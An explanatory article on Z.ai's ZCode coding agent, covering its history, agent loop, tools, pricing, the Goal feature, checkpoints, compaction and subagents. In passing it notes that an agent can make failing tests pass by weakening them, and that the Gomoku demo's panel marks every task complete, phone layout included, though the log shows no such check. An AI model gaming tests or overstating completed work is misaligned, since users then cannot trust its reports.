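# Z.ai's ZCode Agent: design, capabilities and record

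## What is ZCode, and where did its agent come from?

ZCode is a desktop application for programming with an AI agent. The user describes a result, such as a working game or a repaired test, in ordinary language, and the agent plans the work, edits the project's files, runs commands and shows its changes for review. Z.ai, a Beijing company known as Zhipu AI in China, makes ZCode for macOS, Windows and Linux. The download is free, and Z.ai makes money from subscriptions to GLM, the family of language models the agent normally uses. The Beijing Municipal Government reports in *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* that the company grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group at Tsinghua University.

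The first version, in December 2025, put a graphical interface on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Z.ai replaced them with its own ZCode Agent in June 2026 and launched the application internationally on July 1.

### Some terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units often a few characters long. A model might split "scoreboard" into "score" and "board". A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Suppose a project and the conversation about it come to 300,000 tokens. A model with a 200,000-token window has to work from part of that material. GLM-5.2, the model Z.ai paired with ZCode at launch, has a one-million-token window and can take in all of it.

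A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing until the task ends. In its guide to agentic coding, the German university JGU Mainz contrasts this loop with a chat in which the model responds to one command at a time.

The loop needs software around the model, called a harness. Shen (2026), in *Zhipu AI's new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry*, describes it as a control system that lets a model carry out tasks autonomously. The harness gives the model its tools, instructions, memory and permissions. The model acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to do things such as read a file or run a command. The harness carries out each request and returns the result.

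Z.ai's product page, *ZCode*, shows the agent building a small game. A user asks for a browser version of Gomoku with a computer opponent. Gomoku is a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The agent looks in the project folder, finds no existing game and writes three files. It then runs `node --check app.js`, which checks a JavaScript file for syntax errors, and finds none. It removes a web font so that the game will work offline, and finishes with a summary saying that it never opened the game in a browser. The syntax check doesn't test whether the computer opponent plays sensibly or whether a click places a stone.

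Programmers usually keep such a project under Git, a program that records the history of the project's files. A repository is the project folder together with that history. Each commit is a saved step in the history, with a short message such as "Add win detection". A branch is a separate line of commits where a programmer can build a feature without changing the main version. The branch in the Gomoku example is named `feat/gomoku-ai`. A diff shows, line by line, what a change adds and removes. The Gomoku diff adds 734 lines and removes 7.

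The Gomoku example is a guide to the interface, but Z.ai seems to have assembled the picture from more than one run, so it is poor evidence of how well the model performs. The model selector shows "GLM-5.2", yet one line of output is dated April 19, 2026, about two months before Z.ai released that model. The side panel also displays a branch, although Git finds no repository in the folder.

### Application, agent and model

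ZCode is an application with a task list, prompt box, terminal, browser and Git panel. Z.ai built the ZCode Agent to run inside it. GLM-5.2 and its successors are the models that determine the agent's actions.

People mix these parts with other companies' products. Techzine's *Z.ai takes on Cursor and Claude Code with free ZCode* reported at the launch that ZCode accepts outside models if the user supplies a key for them. By November these included Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi models, according to *ZCode AI Review 2026* (Dragos, 2026), a favourable review that contains paid referral links. GLM also works outside ZCode, since Z.ai's subscription, the GLM Coding Plan, covers more than 20 coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. A good result in ZCode may therefore be due to the model, the agent or the fit between them, and a frozen window is not evidence that GLM is a poor model.

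The ZCode application also differs from the programs in which most developers write code. An integrated development environment, or IDE, centres on a text editor, with tools for running and testing code around it. Cursor, one of ZCode's main competitors, keeps the editor and adds an agent, while ZCode centres on the prompt box. The programmer Flavio Copes tried ZCode on the repository of a website with more than 1,700 posts and reported in *A deep dive into ZCode* (2026) that it has no traditional code editor and is not a modified copy of VS Code, Microsoft's widely used editor. Copes thought it suited people who want the agent to write code while they review it.

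In a documentation page also titled *ZCode*, Z.ai calls the application an "Agentic Development Environment". The term is marketing, but it fits the layout. Users can still browse files, type commands into a terminal and inspect diffs, though mostly to supervise the agent.

Support for the three operating systems is uneven. Z.ai labelled the Linux version a beta at launch. Amplifying's *ZCode*, a profile from November 2026, still listed it as a beta, though Dragos considered Linux fully supported by then.

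### From a front end to an agent of its own

Z.ai released the first version, then spelled "Z Code", in late December 2025. Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Lightweight AI Code Editor Z Code* (2025) described it as a light desktop editor in which developers could switch between Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. These were already complete agents. Claude Code, for example, reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands, as Anthropic's *Overview* explains. Z.ai added a visual way to use them. Users could return to an earlier step of a conversation, change it and run it again, and had to approve risky actions such as file edits and commands.

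Z.ai listed the product on Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new software, on January 22, 2026. The listing, Product Hunt's *Z Code* (2026), described an application that "combines the best AI agents with your existing tools". An early review, Bitdoze's *Z Code Review*, covered a version that ran only on macOS and Windows. That version already had a file manager, a terminal, a Git panel, a browser preview and control from a phone, and after every message it saved a checkpoint that the user could return to. Much of today's application is therefore older than the ZCode Agent.

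Under this arrangement, Z.ai had little say over the agent loop, the part that most affects a model's performance, because the loop belonged to a competitor. Anthropic wrote the instructions and tools inside Claude Code and tuned them for its own models, and the other two companies did the same with their agents. Z.ai could still improve the interface around an agent and offer GLM as a model.

With ZCode 3.0, released on June 13, 2026, Z.ai moved the application entirely to an agent core it had developed itself and adapted it to GLM-5.2, according to DoNews' *智谱发布ZCode 3.0* (2026). Later versions would focus on that agent, and Z.ai would stop maintaining the connections to third-party ones. The release also added a workspace that groups tasks, a project knowledge base called Zread and a graph of Git branches. On the same day, Z.ai opened GLM-5.2, which has a million-token window, to all Coding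 Plan subscribers.

The DoNews brief is labelled as AI-generated, so on its own it is weak support for the most important date in the product's history, but other evidence fits it. In a comment on the July listing, Product Hunt's *ZCode*, a user who had worked with ZCode since the first version said the 3.0 upgrade was a big improvement and praised the "in-house ZCode Agent". Copes, writing after August, found that the application ran only its own agent.

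Z.ai did not update all of its descriptions. In July it still promised on its product page to combine "the best AI agents", the same wording as in the January listing, and it still advertises "multi-framework compatibility" in its documentation. Since version 3.0, users can choose Claude as the model, and the ZCode Agent then sends its requests to Anthropic's servers. Claude Code is a separate agent that does not run inside ZCode, though a newcomer could easily conclude from Z.ai's descriptions that it does.

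With its own harness, Z.ai could decide which instructions the model receives, which tools it has and how much of a project goes into its context window. It could also adjust the model and the harness to each other. GLM-5.2 was a natural fit for this work, since Z.ai's public page for the model family, *GLM 5*, presents it as a model for "long-horizon tasks", which take many steps over a long time. DoNews credited the new core with better long-range reasoning, tool use and work on large projects, but gave no measurements. Even with measurements, a change of model on the same day would have made it hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the agent.

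### The July launch and the versions since

Z.ai introduced ZCode to an international audience on July 1, 2026, as the official harness for GLM-5.2. It had already been available in China for six months, though several reports treated it as a new product. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI launches ZCode to challenge Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* described it as a dedicated agent that handles files, terminal output, browser content and Git changes in a single workflow. Z.ai offered new users a five-day trial with up to five million tokens a day and raised existing subscribers' quotas by half until the end of July.

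Z.ai had clear commercial reasons to own the tool. It had published the weights of GLM-5.2, the parameters that make up the model, under a licence that lets other companies host it and sell access, so developers could use the model without paying Z.ai. A free application that connects most easily to Z.ai's own subscription brings some of those developers back. Shen called harnesses a major battleground between Chinese and American laboratories, and TechCentral.ie's *Chinese Z.ai launches ZCode, challenges Cursor and Claude Code* (2026) took the launch as a sign of Chinese developers' international ambitions. Dependence on American agents had also begun to look risky. Techzine noted that the United States temporarily blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models around the time of GLM-5.2's release. In the week of ZCode's launch, Anthropic was removing hidden code that tracked Chinese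 users of Claude Code. None of the launch reports gives these events as Z.ai's reason for building its own agent, and work on the agent must have started before them.

On August 11 Z.ai announced that ZCode had passed one million users. It also formally introduced four features: Goal, for long tasks with a stated aim; subagents, to which the main agent can hand part of a task; remote control; and tasks that run when Z.ai has spare capacity. Goal had already appeared on the product page in July. The Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times), in *智谱ZCode用户突破100万 推动复杂任务自主交付* (2026), summed up the company's strategy as a foundation model, a coding harness and a subscription. The user count is Z.ai's own and does not separate regular users from people who had tried the application once. By November 22 Amplifying had counted only 2,119 pull requests, or proposed changes to shared repositories,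 that carried a ZCode attribution on the code-hosting site GitHub. That count is a minimum, since it leaves out private projects and any work that developers submitted under their own names alone.

GLM-5.3 followed on August 14. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and keeps the million-token window. Copes attributes its gains to further training on longer engineering tasks. Later that month, Z.ai added GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model that can process images, so the agent could use it to look at a page it had just built.

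The most serious episode in ZCode's short history came in September. *Z.ai's ZCode crisis exposes AI coding's enterprise trust gap* (Li, 2026) reported that ZCode had been packaging users' repositories and trying to upload them. Z.ai apologised and then published the application's source code, according to TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026).

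Z.ai continued to release several new versions a month. The table lists the main ones, taken from Releasebot's copy of the changelog, *ZCode Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Version | Selected changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 19 | 3.14.0 | Workflows, in which one script coordinates several subagents; separate modes for office work and coding |
| October 20 | 3.16.2 | Remote sessions that continue after the user's connection drops; a search function with which the agent finds tools as it needs them |
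| November 3 | 3.17.2 | One-click publication of websites; tighter permissions; macOS 13 or later required |
| November 13 | 3.18.2 | Voice input; worktrees, which are separate working copies of a repository for parallel tasks |
| November 23 | 4.0.0 | GLM-5.4, with vision and stronger general coding |
| December 1 | 4.1.2 | Control of the user's own Chrome or Edge browser; worktrees for remote projects |

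As of early December 2026, the current version of ZCode is 4.1.2, and the newest model in it is GLM-5.4. Subagents can run on a different model from the main agent. When the main agent uses GLM-5.4, the built-in subagents use GLM-5.3-Flash by default.

The quick succession of models makes ZCode harder to judge. Most launch reports cover GLM-5.2, while the longer hands-on reviews cover GLM-5.3. Subscribers also can't easily check the earlier results. Dragos found that by November the Coding Plan was automatically sending GLM-5.2 requests to GLM-5.3.

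## How does the agent turn a request into a code change?

A turn starts when the user sends a message and ends when the agent reports back. In between, the model may read dozens of files and run many commands through the harness.

*The Z.ai Ecosystem in Practice* (2026), a slide deck based on Z.ai's public pages, describes ZCode as three layers. The GLM model is at the top. The ZCode Agent, in the middle, manages tasks, permissions, context, tool calls and review. The tools for files, the terminal, the browser and Git are at the bottom. Developers can compare this description with the published source code. Dragos lists the code's licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone modify and redistribute it.

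### What the model receives

Before the model chooses an action, the harness assembles a single long text for it. In coding agents, this text usually opens with a system prompt, which gives the developer's standing instructions on how the agent should work. It also includes a description of each tool, with the tool's name, its purpose and the information a call must contain. For a tool that reads files, a call would contain the file's path and perhaps a range of lines.

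Tool descriptions can take up a lot of space, especially once the user has installed extensions. Z.ai added tool search in October, so the harness should no longer have to describe every tool in every request.

According to Dragos, ZCode next looks for the project's own instructions in a file called `AGENTS.md` in the project's top folder, and loads it into every conversation. A second `AGENTS.md`, in the user's home directory, applies to all projects. A team might use the project file to explain how the code is organised, or to tell the agent to run the tests before it finishes.

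The last part is the request itself. The user can attach other material to it from the prompt box:

| Input | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Attachment | A screenshot, document or list of requirements |
| `@` | A reference to a file in the project |
| `#` | The context of an earlier conversation |
| `/` | A saved prompt |
| `$$` | A skill, which is a set of written instructions for one kind of task |

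If the user references a file with `@`, as in "fix the date format in @post.js", the agent can open it at once instead of searching for it. In *A deep dive into ZCode*, Copes recommends giving the agent one goal per task, pointing to evidence with `@` and explaining how the agent can check its result.

According to The Rundown AI, a site with guides to AI tools, the agent's context also includes the state of Git and the current permissions. Most of the project's code enters the context only later, when the agent opens the files.

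### The loop

The harness sends the text to the model and acts on the response. A simplified version of the loop that coding agents share looks like this:

```
context = standing instructions + tool descriptions
        + project instructions + user's request

repeat:
    response = model(context)
    add response to context

    if response contains no tool calls:
        show response to the user
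        stop

    for each tool call in response:
        if the settings allow it or the user approves it:
            result = run the tool call
        else:
            result = "permission denied"
        add result to context
```

A response can contain ordinary text, tool calls or both. In the Gomoku example on Z.ai's home page, a sentence or two about what the agent is going to do comes before most of the tool calls. A request to run the syntax check might look like this:

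```json
{"tool": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "node --check app.js"}}
```

The tool's name here is invented, and the exact format depends on the model's provider. The harness reads the request, checks it against the permission settings, runs the command and adds the output to the context. Then it calls the model again.

Errors also go back to the model. If the agent asks for a file that doesn't exist, the model gets an error message and can search for the right name. If a test fails with "expected 5, received 4" and a line number, the model can use those details to work on a fix. With a chat assistant that has no tools, the user would have to run the test and paste in the message.

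The loop stops when the model responds without a tool call, so in an ordinary turn the model determines when the work is finished, and it may stop too early. ZCode's Goal feature adds a separate check for longer tasks.

GLM-5.3 generates reasoning before it responds. Copes found three levels of reasoning effort and no way to turn reasoning off. Copes uses the highest for debugging and multi-file changes, and the lowest for renames and small edits. Higher effort uses up a subscription faster.

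Much of the cost of a turn comes from resending the conversation, which the harness has to do at every call because the model keeps nothing between calls. Suppose a turn starts with 30,000 tokens of instructions and files, and the agent then makes ten tool calls, one after another, each of which adds 2,000 tokens. The context is 50,000 tokens long at the end, but the harness has sent 440,000 tokens over the eleven calls to the model.

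The provider caches its processed form of the earlier text for a while and charges less when the same text is sent again, which makes the repetition affordable. For GLM-5.3, Dragos lists 6.9 credits per 10,000 tokens of new input, 1.7 for cached input and 24 for output. In the example, 50,000 input tokens are new and 390,000 are repeated, so the input costs about 101 credits with perfect caching and 304 without it. The cheapest subscription allows 2,000 credits every five hours, so even this short turn would use about a twentieth of the allowance before counting output. Outside peak hours, the charge is half as much.

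### Planning, reading and editing

A plan is text that the model writes early in a turn. It stays in the context and influences the steps that follow, and the user can see it as a checklist. ZCode also has a plan mode, in which the agent waits for approval of its plan before it edits anything. Copes recommends this mode for large changes, because a wrong assumption is much quicker to find in a plan than in a large diff.

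The plan depends heavily on the request. *The Z.ai Ecosystem in Practice* gives the example of refactoring an online shop's checkout, which means reorganising its code without changing what it does. The user also tells the agent to make the integration tests pass, which gives it a way to check its work, and to work on a separate branch, which keeps unfinished code out of the main version.

An agent can find the relevant code by listing folders, searching for text and opening files. A search for `formatDate` would return each file and line where that name occurs, and the agent could then read only those files. But the results may include unrelated functions that share the name. ZCode can therefore connect to language servers, according to Dragos. These programs analyse code in a particular language and can find a function's definition and report mismatched types.

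Copes's test on a website's repository shows this kind of exploration. The task involved no editing. Copes asked for up to four ways to improve the latest post, without saying which post that was. The agent read through the repository and, after Copes approved a shell command, found the post and compared it with the rest of the site. It reported dead-end links, a long section without a table of contents and an inconsistent time zone. Copes considered the suggestions useful.

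The agent can write a whole file or change part of one, actions that appear in the Gomoku log as "Wrote" and "Updated". Coding agents commonly make a partial change by giving the exact passage to replace and the new text. To correct a rule in the game, the model might replace `count > 5` with `count >= 5`. This uses far fewer tokens than rewriting the file and leaves the other lines unchanged. If the passage no longer matches the file, for example because the user has changed it, the edit fails and the agent has to read the file again.

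### Commands and the browser

Terminal commands let the agent do almost anything a programmer can do by typing. It can install a library, start a local web server, run tests or view the project's Git history. The model gets back text, usually the command's output and a code that indicates success or failure.

A passing test suite is good evidence only about the behaviour the tests cover. An agent can also make a failing test pass by weakening it, so changes to test files deserve a close look.

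The agent can use a browser when working on web pages. The Rundown AI describes a single loop of file edits, terminal work, live preview and screenshots. *The Z.ai Ecosystem in Practice* adds that the screenshots remain in the task's context, so the agent can compare the page before and after an edit. A screenshot can show a fault such as a button hidden behind a menu, even when the code is valid and every test passes.

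GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 accept only text, so they can't process screenshots directly. Z.ai addressed this with a separate image-analysis service that the agent can call as a tool, and with GLM-5.3-Flash, which Copes says ZCode uses for visual work. GLM-5.4 can process images itself.

ZCode's browser automation is meant to let the agent test how a page responds when it is used. A screenshot of a game board shows whether the squares line up, but the agent has to click on the board to find out whether a stone appears. Version 4.1.2 added control of the user's own Chrome or Edge browser, which should make it easier to test pages that require a login, because the user has often signed in already.

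### Reviewing, committing and undoing changes

At the end of a turn, ZCode lists the files the agent changed and the number of lines added and removed in each. The user can open the diffs and then ask for corrections, undo the work or commit it.

ZCode uses its own checkpoints to undo changes, while commits are stored in Git. Dragos notes that the user can undo only the latest changes or go further back. In ZCode's Git panel, the user can see which files have changed, write a commit message, commit with one click, switch branches and browse the history. A commit remains in the repository even if the user later deletes the conversation or uninstalls ZCode.

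Restoring files doesn't undo everything a command has done. If the agent has deleted rows from a database or sent a request to a website, restoring the code won't bring back the rows or recall the request.

A diff is also limited because it shows only the lines that changed. If the agent swaps the order of two inputs to a function, the diff shows the new order but not the code elsewhere that still uses the old one. Tests or a language server may catch the problem, but a reviewer who reads only the diff probably won't.

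Users don't have to review anything before a commit. The agent can run Git itself to commit changes, and Dragos lists committing among its actions. A user who wants to see every change first has to tell the agent or choose a stricter approval setting. Copes advises using Git whatever the setting.

### Skills, MCP servers and other extensions

`AGENTS.md` suits instructions that apply to every task. For instructions that matter only sometimes, ZCode has skills, which are Markdown files (plain text with simple formatting) that each explain how to do one kind of job. For example, a team could write a skill for preparing a release that lists the steps in order and the checks to run. The user can then call it with `$$` instead of explaining the procedure again.

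ZCode stores skills in the same folders as Claude Code, under `.claude/skills/`, so developers who switch can keep the ones they have. Claude Code reads project instructions from `CLAUDE.md`, but Dragos found that ZCode copies them into `AGENTS.md` during setup and from then on reads only that file. A team that uses both programs therefore has to update both files, or the two agents will gradually follow different rules.

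Skills add knowledge but no new abilities. To add abilities, ZCode supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools. MCP Directory's *ZCode vs Claude Code* explains that ZCode acts as the client. It gets the list of tools from the server and makes them available to the model. When the model calls a tool, ZCode forwards the call to the server and adds the result to the context. With a server for the company's bug tracker, for example, the agent could read a bug report, fix the code and mark the report as resolved.

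Z.ai provides four MCP services of its own, which analyse images, search the web, extract the content of web pages and summarise repositories. The repository service, Zread, can give the agent an overview of unfamiliar code before it starts to edit. The slide deck describes the services as part of the subscription at no extra cost, but they use up its allowance. Dragos lists a charge of 1.2 credits for each web search, page or Zread call, and the same per-token rate for image analysis as for GLM-5.3-Flash.

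A plugin bundles extensions so that the user can install them together. It can contain skills, commands, MCP connections, language servers, specialised agents and hooks. ZCode can also access Claude Code's plugin marketplace. The plugins Copes found included tools for browser automation, Android emulation, video and office documents.

Unlike the other extensions, hooks don't depend on the model's choices. A hook automatically runs an action when a certain event occurs, such as running a formatter after every edit. The model can fail to follow an instruction in `AGENTS.md` to format the code, so a hook is better for rules that must hold every time.

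### The Gomoku example, step by step

The Gomoku run on Z.ai's home page, *ZCode*, shows most of this process in one place, but it is promotional material and may not show the advertised product. The log is dated April 19, 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 or its own agent, and the time in the log matches the one next to the user's request. Unless Z.ai was already testing early versions of both, the run comes from a different model and a different agent. The Decoder nevertheless published the picture of the run at the launch with a caption crediting GLM-5.2.

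The panels around the log also differ from it in more than the Git branch. The terminal is open in the `zcode-website` folder, while the agent works in `gomoku-ai`. The working time is just over three minutes in the log but two minutes in the Goal panel. The example is still useful for following the order of the work.

The user asks for a game with a "smart algorithm" that makes strategic moves and detects wins accurately. The agent starts with a search and a listing of the folder, and the listing fails. It then says it will check what the folder contains, but it runs `git status --short`, which lists uncommitted changes in a repository. The command returns two irrelevant macOS warnings and an error message that the folder is not a Git repository.

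The agent concluded from this that there was no existing game. It was probably right, but the log doesn't prove it, since a folder without Git can still contain a finished program. A successful listing would have shown whether the folder contained one. If the folder had already contained an `index.html`, the same reasoning could have led the agent to overwrite the user's work.

The agent next writes three files: `index.html` (62 lines) for the page's structure, `styles.css` (200 lines) for its appearance, and `app.js` (471 lines) for the rules and the computer opponent. According to the agent's summary, the opponent scores each empty point near the existing stones for attack and defence, with a preference for the centre, and plays the one with the highest score. There is no mention in the summary of a search through later moves, so a player who builds two threats at once might well beat the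 opponent.

Then the agent runs `node --check app.js`. Node.js is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and with this option it reads the file without running it. The command prints nothing, which means that the file is valid JavaScript. Many serious faults would produce the same result, as these hypothetical examples show:

| Fault | Result of `node --check app.js` |
|---|---|
| `app.js` lacks a closing bracket | Syntax error |
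| The rule for a win is `count > 5`, so five stones don't win | No error |
| The code calls `checkWinn()`, but the function's name is `checkWin()` | No error |
| `app.js` looks for a button under a name that `index.html` doesn't use | No error |
| `styles.css` pushes the board off a phone's screen | No error |

The misspelled function would stop the game the first time the browser reached that line. The wrong rule for a win would be harder to notice, because the game would run normally until someone got five in a row.

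Around the time of the check, the agent also announces a review of the scoring code for special cases, such as draws and lines of more than five stones. The log records no separate action for this review. The model may have gone over the code in its reasoning, since the code was still in its context, but the user has only the agent's announcement, which is weaker evidence than command output.

The agent finds one thing to improve, which is that the page loads a font from the web, so part of its design depends on an internet connection. The agent deletes six lines from `index.html` and replaces one in `styles.css`. The user hadn't asked for a game that works offline, but the change is small and sensible. It also leaves `app.js` untouched, so the earlier syntax check remains valid.

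ZCode shows 734 lines added and 7 removed. These figures count every edit, including lines that the agent wrote and then deleted. The three finished files contain 727 lines, which is how much code a user has to review. Because all three files are new, Git would normally count 727 additions and no deletions, but the Git panel in the picture also shows 734 and 7.

In its closing summary, the agent reports that the syntax check passed but that it did not test the game in a browser, a step it leaves to the user. This disclosure is useful because the Goal panel beside it marks all five parts of the task as complete, including a board that adapts to phones in portrait and landscape. The log contains no sign that the agent viewed the board at any screen size.

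## How does the agent keep a long task going over many turns?

A small job such as the Gomoku game fits in one turn, but moving a project to a new version of a library often takes more than one. Suppose an online shop uses a library to exchange data with other services. Version 5 of the library replaces `client.fetch()` with `client.request()`, which returns its data in a different form. Sixty files call the old function. The agent has to find the calls, change each one, run the tests and fix whatever breaks, which could take a few hundred tool calls.

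The record of this work keeps growing, and the amount of text the harness resends grows even faster. In the earlier example, a turn with ten tool calls used 440,000 input tokens. A turn with a hundred such calls would use about 13.1 million, roughly thirty times as many.

If the record outgrows the context window, the harness has to drop or summarise the older parts. For example, the user may have written at the start that the agent must not change the web addresses the shop's mobile app relies on. If a summary omits that instruction, the agent can change the addresses and break the app, even while following every instruction it still has.

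Errors also build on one another. An agent that misreads the new return format in the first file may repeat the mistake in the other fifty-nine, and each changed file makes the mistake look more like the project's normal style. If every step had an independent 1% chance of error, all of a hundred steps would succeed only 37% of the time. If the agent caught and repaired nine in ten errors as it went, the figure would be 90%.

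### Working towards a Goal

In an ordinary task, the agent stops when it has a response to give. *A deep dive into ZCode* contrasts this with a Goal, for which the agent goes through planning, work and verification repeatedly until it reaches an outcome. The user starts one by typing `/goal` and the objective:

```
/goal Move the shop to version 5 of the library. No file may
still call client.fetch(), and the full test suite must pass
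without changes to the existing tests.
```

ZCode stores the objective, called a Goal, in the session's state, according to MCP Directory. An instruction in an ordinary message can get lost among later messages, but ZCode tracks the Goal separately. Each session can have only one Goal, which the user can pause, resume, replace or clear with commands, or change in plain language.

The agent then divides the objective into a checklist. For the shop, the items might be to read the library's migration notes, update the shared code, change the remaining calls and run the tests. The agent works on them for a round and can revise the plan as it learns more. At the end of the round, ZCode checks the result against the objective. If tests in the checkout folder still fail, another round begins without the user having to type "continue".

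Dragos describes several ways for a run to stop:

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| The check finds the objective met and no checklist item is open | ZCode marks the Goal as complete |
| The user pauses the Goal or stops the running task | The Goal pauses and keeps its files, completed rounds and tool history |
| The agent repeats itself without making progress | ZCode stops the run and notifies the user |
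| The subscription's five-hour allowance runs out | Work stops until the allowance refills |

A paused Goal survives closing the session. Goals did not stop for lack of progress until version 3.17.2, in November. The new stop limits the waste from an agent that goes in circles, but an agent that steadily makes the wrong change to sixty files is making progress by most measures. Dragos's view that Goals are now safe to leave running overnight is therefore too generous.

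During the run, a panel shows the Goal's status, the elapsed time, the tokens used and the number of rounds. Checklist items stay with the round where they first appeared, so the user can see what the agent tried and when. On Z.ai's home page, *ZCode*, the panel for the Gomoku game shows "5/5" and 89,000 tokens. The five items cover the board, the player's moves and win detection, the computer opponent, the layout on phones, and the rules and restart controls.

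Real projects can use far more tokens. MCP Directory cites one user's task that took 27% of a weekly quota, about 55 million tokens, and advises users to keep Goals narrow and watch the token counter.

### Who decides that the work is finished?

Unlike an ordinary turn, a Goal has a completion check, which the two most detailed reviews describe differently. According to MCP Directory, an independent verification step follows every round, and Z.ai calls the design "failed-closed", meaning that the Goal stays open unless the check finds it met. Dragos writes that the agent looks at changed files, command output and test results. A plan, a checklist or hours of effort don't count as proof, and one unfinished item blocks completion.

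So the agent can't complete a Goal just by announcing that it has finished. But neither review identifies the model that judges whether the Goal is complete, or establishes whether that model starts with a fresh context. The "independent" step could use a separate model or just be another request to the same model with the same conversation.

The distinction matters because, after two hours of work, the conversation is full of the agent's arguments that its approach is right, and a model that judges the result from inside that conversation is likely to accept them. Other companies have chosen different designs. In Claude Code, a separate small model reads the conversation after each turn and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible, according to Anthropic's documentation. In Kimi Code, a Chinese competitor, the working agent itself decides when the goal is complete,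 according to its maker, Moonshot AI. Claude Code's design avoids some of the bias, but its judge can still miss a fault that never came up in the conversation.

Azam's *Fable 5 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol on an NP-Hard Problem*, published by July 17, tests Claude Code's `/goal` command. This undercuts the common claim that Claude Code has no direct equivalent of ZCode's Goal. MCP Directory made that claim in July, and Dragos's comparison table still listed no equivalent in November.

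Azam tested two models on the design of a fibre-optic network, with and without the goal commands of Claude Code and Codex. The commands did not greatly improve the results. Extra rounds sometimes led to a better solution and sometimes just developed a bad idea further. Unlike a library upgrade, an optimisation problem has no obvious end point, so the result may not apply to ZCode's typical uses. It is still a good reason not to turn every request into a Goal.

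Even an impartial check can test only the condition it is given. In *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver*, Kenny (2026) describes a screen that looks complete but stores nothing, and warns that more rounds produce such failures faster and with less effort. In the online shop, the agent could replace every `client.fetch()`, pass every test and still leave an untested refund page showing an empty list.

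The objective therefore needs careful wording. Moonshot AI warns against goals such as "Find all bugs in this codebase", which don't define when the agent should stop. For code migrations, OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, a guide to the similar command in Codex, recommends a clear stopping condition, a way to prove progress, intermediate checkpoints and a progress log. A user could add the refund page to the shop's objective and ask the agent to open that page in the browser.

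Dragos suggests trying the check first on a small Goal, adding a README file, and watching whether the agent reads the file before declaring success. A harder trial would be a Goal that can't succeed, such as passing two contradictory tests without editing either. ZCode should stop or report the problem, and a verdict of "complete" would be a serious warning sign.

### Follow-up messages, forks and checkpoints

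The user can also continue a task by sending a follow-up message. It joins the existing conversation, so the agent still has the files it has read and the results of its commands. For example, after the agent has upgraded the checkout folder, the user can just write "now do the same for the reports". In a new task, the user would have to explain the upgrade again or link the old conversation with `#`.

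The Gomoku example has a "Fork" button next to the user's message. In other coding agents, such as Kiro, a fork starts a new conversation from an earlier turn and leaves the original unchanged, so the user can try two approaches from the same starting point. With a fork, the shop's developer could let the agent read the migration notes once, then have one session change every call directly and another write a small adapter that imitates the old function. However, forking a conversation doesn't necessarily copy the project, and if both sessions work in the same folder, their edits will get mixed up.

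ZCode creates a checkpoint with every message for going back to an earlier point. Z.ai kept this feature when it removed the code for uploading repository snapshots in September.

Ideally, a checkpoint restores the conversation along with the files. If the user restores the old checkout code but the conversation still contains the agent's report that it upgraded the folder, the agent may skip the folder or try to edit lines that no longer exist. Kiro rewinds both together for this reason. Dragos calls ZCode's feature "conversation-level rollback", which suggests that it also rewinds both.

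Checkpoints may not cover every change to the files. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes checkpoints that track changes made with the agent's editing tools. If an agent upgrading the shop instead wrote a short script to replace all the calls at once, such a checkpoint would not record those edits. A user can test whether ZCode has the same gap by asking the agent to create a file with a terminal command, then undoing the turn and checking whether the file disappears.

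Installed libraries are another likely exception. If the agent has installed version 5 and the user goes back to code written for version 4, the shop may fail until someone reinstalls the old version. A Git commit before each stage of the upgrade is a more dependable way to restore the project's tracked files, because Git records their contents whichever tool changed them.

### When the conversation no longer fits

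A task can run for a long time before it fills GLM-5.2's one-million-token context window. The Decoder reported Z.ai's claim that a window this size lets the agent handle multi-step tasks without losing context. A task that starts with 30,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per tool call would fill the window after 485 calls. A long Goal can make that many calls, and a user who connects a model with a smaller window will run out of context sooner.

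The harness then has to shorten the conversation, which developers call compaction. *OpenCode Context Management Research* describes how OpenCode, another coding agent, does this in two stages. OpenCode first removes old tool output, then has a language model summarise the rest under five headings: the goal, the instructions, the discoveries, the work accomplished and the files involved.

The order makes sense because the agent can reopen a file if the harness deletes its contents from the conversation. The sentence about the mobile app exists only in the conversation, so a careless summary can lose it for good. Anthropic notes that Claude Code reduces this risk by keeping the original messages in the session's transcript, where the agent can still refer to them.

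ZCode's own method of shortening a conversation is less clear, and neither Dragos nor Copes describes it. Developers can look for it in the source code, but Z.ai published the code without its commit history (Stan, 2026, *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history*), so they can't use that history to see how compaction worked in the versions that most reviewers tested.

The harness also determines when compaction starts. Copes's settings for running GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code raise the limit to one million tokens, so Claude Code uses more of the context window before it summarises. The same model can therefore lose details earlier in one harness than in another.

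Whatever method ZCode uses, information is more likely to survive if it also exists outside the conversation. A Goal's objective is stored in the session's state, and the project's permanent rules are in `AGENTS.md`. Kenny uses the repository to carry decisions from one session to the next. For the shop, the agent could keep a file that lists the finished folders, the remaining problems and the rule about the mobile app. After a compaction or in a new session, it could read that file instead of reconstructing the work from the code.

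### Subagents

Subagents also keep the main conversation short. Each has its own context window, so the main agent can hand over a job that involves a lot of reading and get back only the result. If a subagent reads 200,000 tokens of code to find every use of `client.fetch()` and returns a 1,000-token list, the main agent's context grows by about 1,000 tokens.

The drawback is that a subagent may not receive everything the user told the main agent. If the main agent writes "upgrade the calls in the accounts folder" and leaves out the rule about the mobile app, the subagent may break that rule. The main agent also can't easily check the subagent's report if the evidence stays in the subagent's context. A good assignment repeats the relevant rules and includes a request for file names and test output.

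ZCode had subagents before it had the ZCode Agent. Bitdoze listed several built-in ones in its review of the earlier version, including subagents for analysing bugs and reviewing code, each with its own instructions and tool permissions. Since version 3.17.2, a subtask's permissions have had to match those of the main session.

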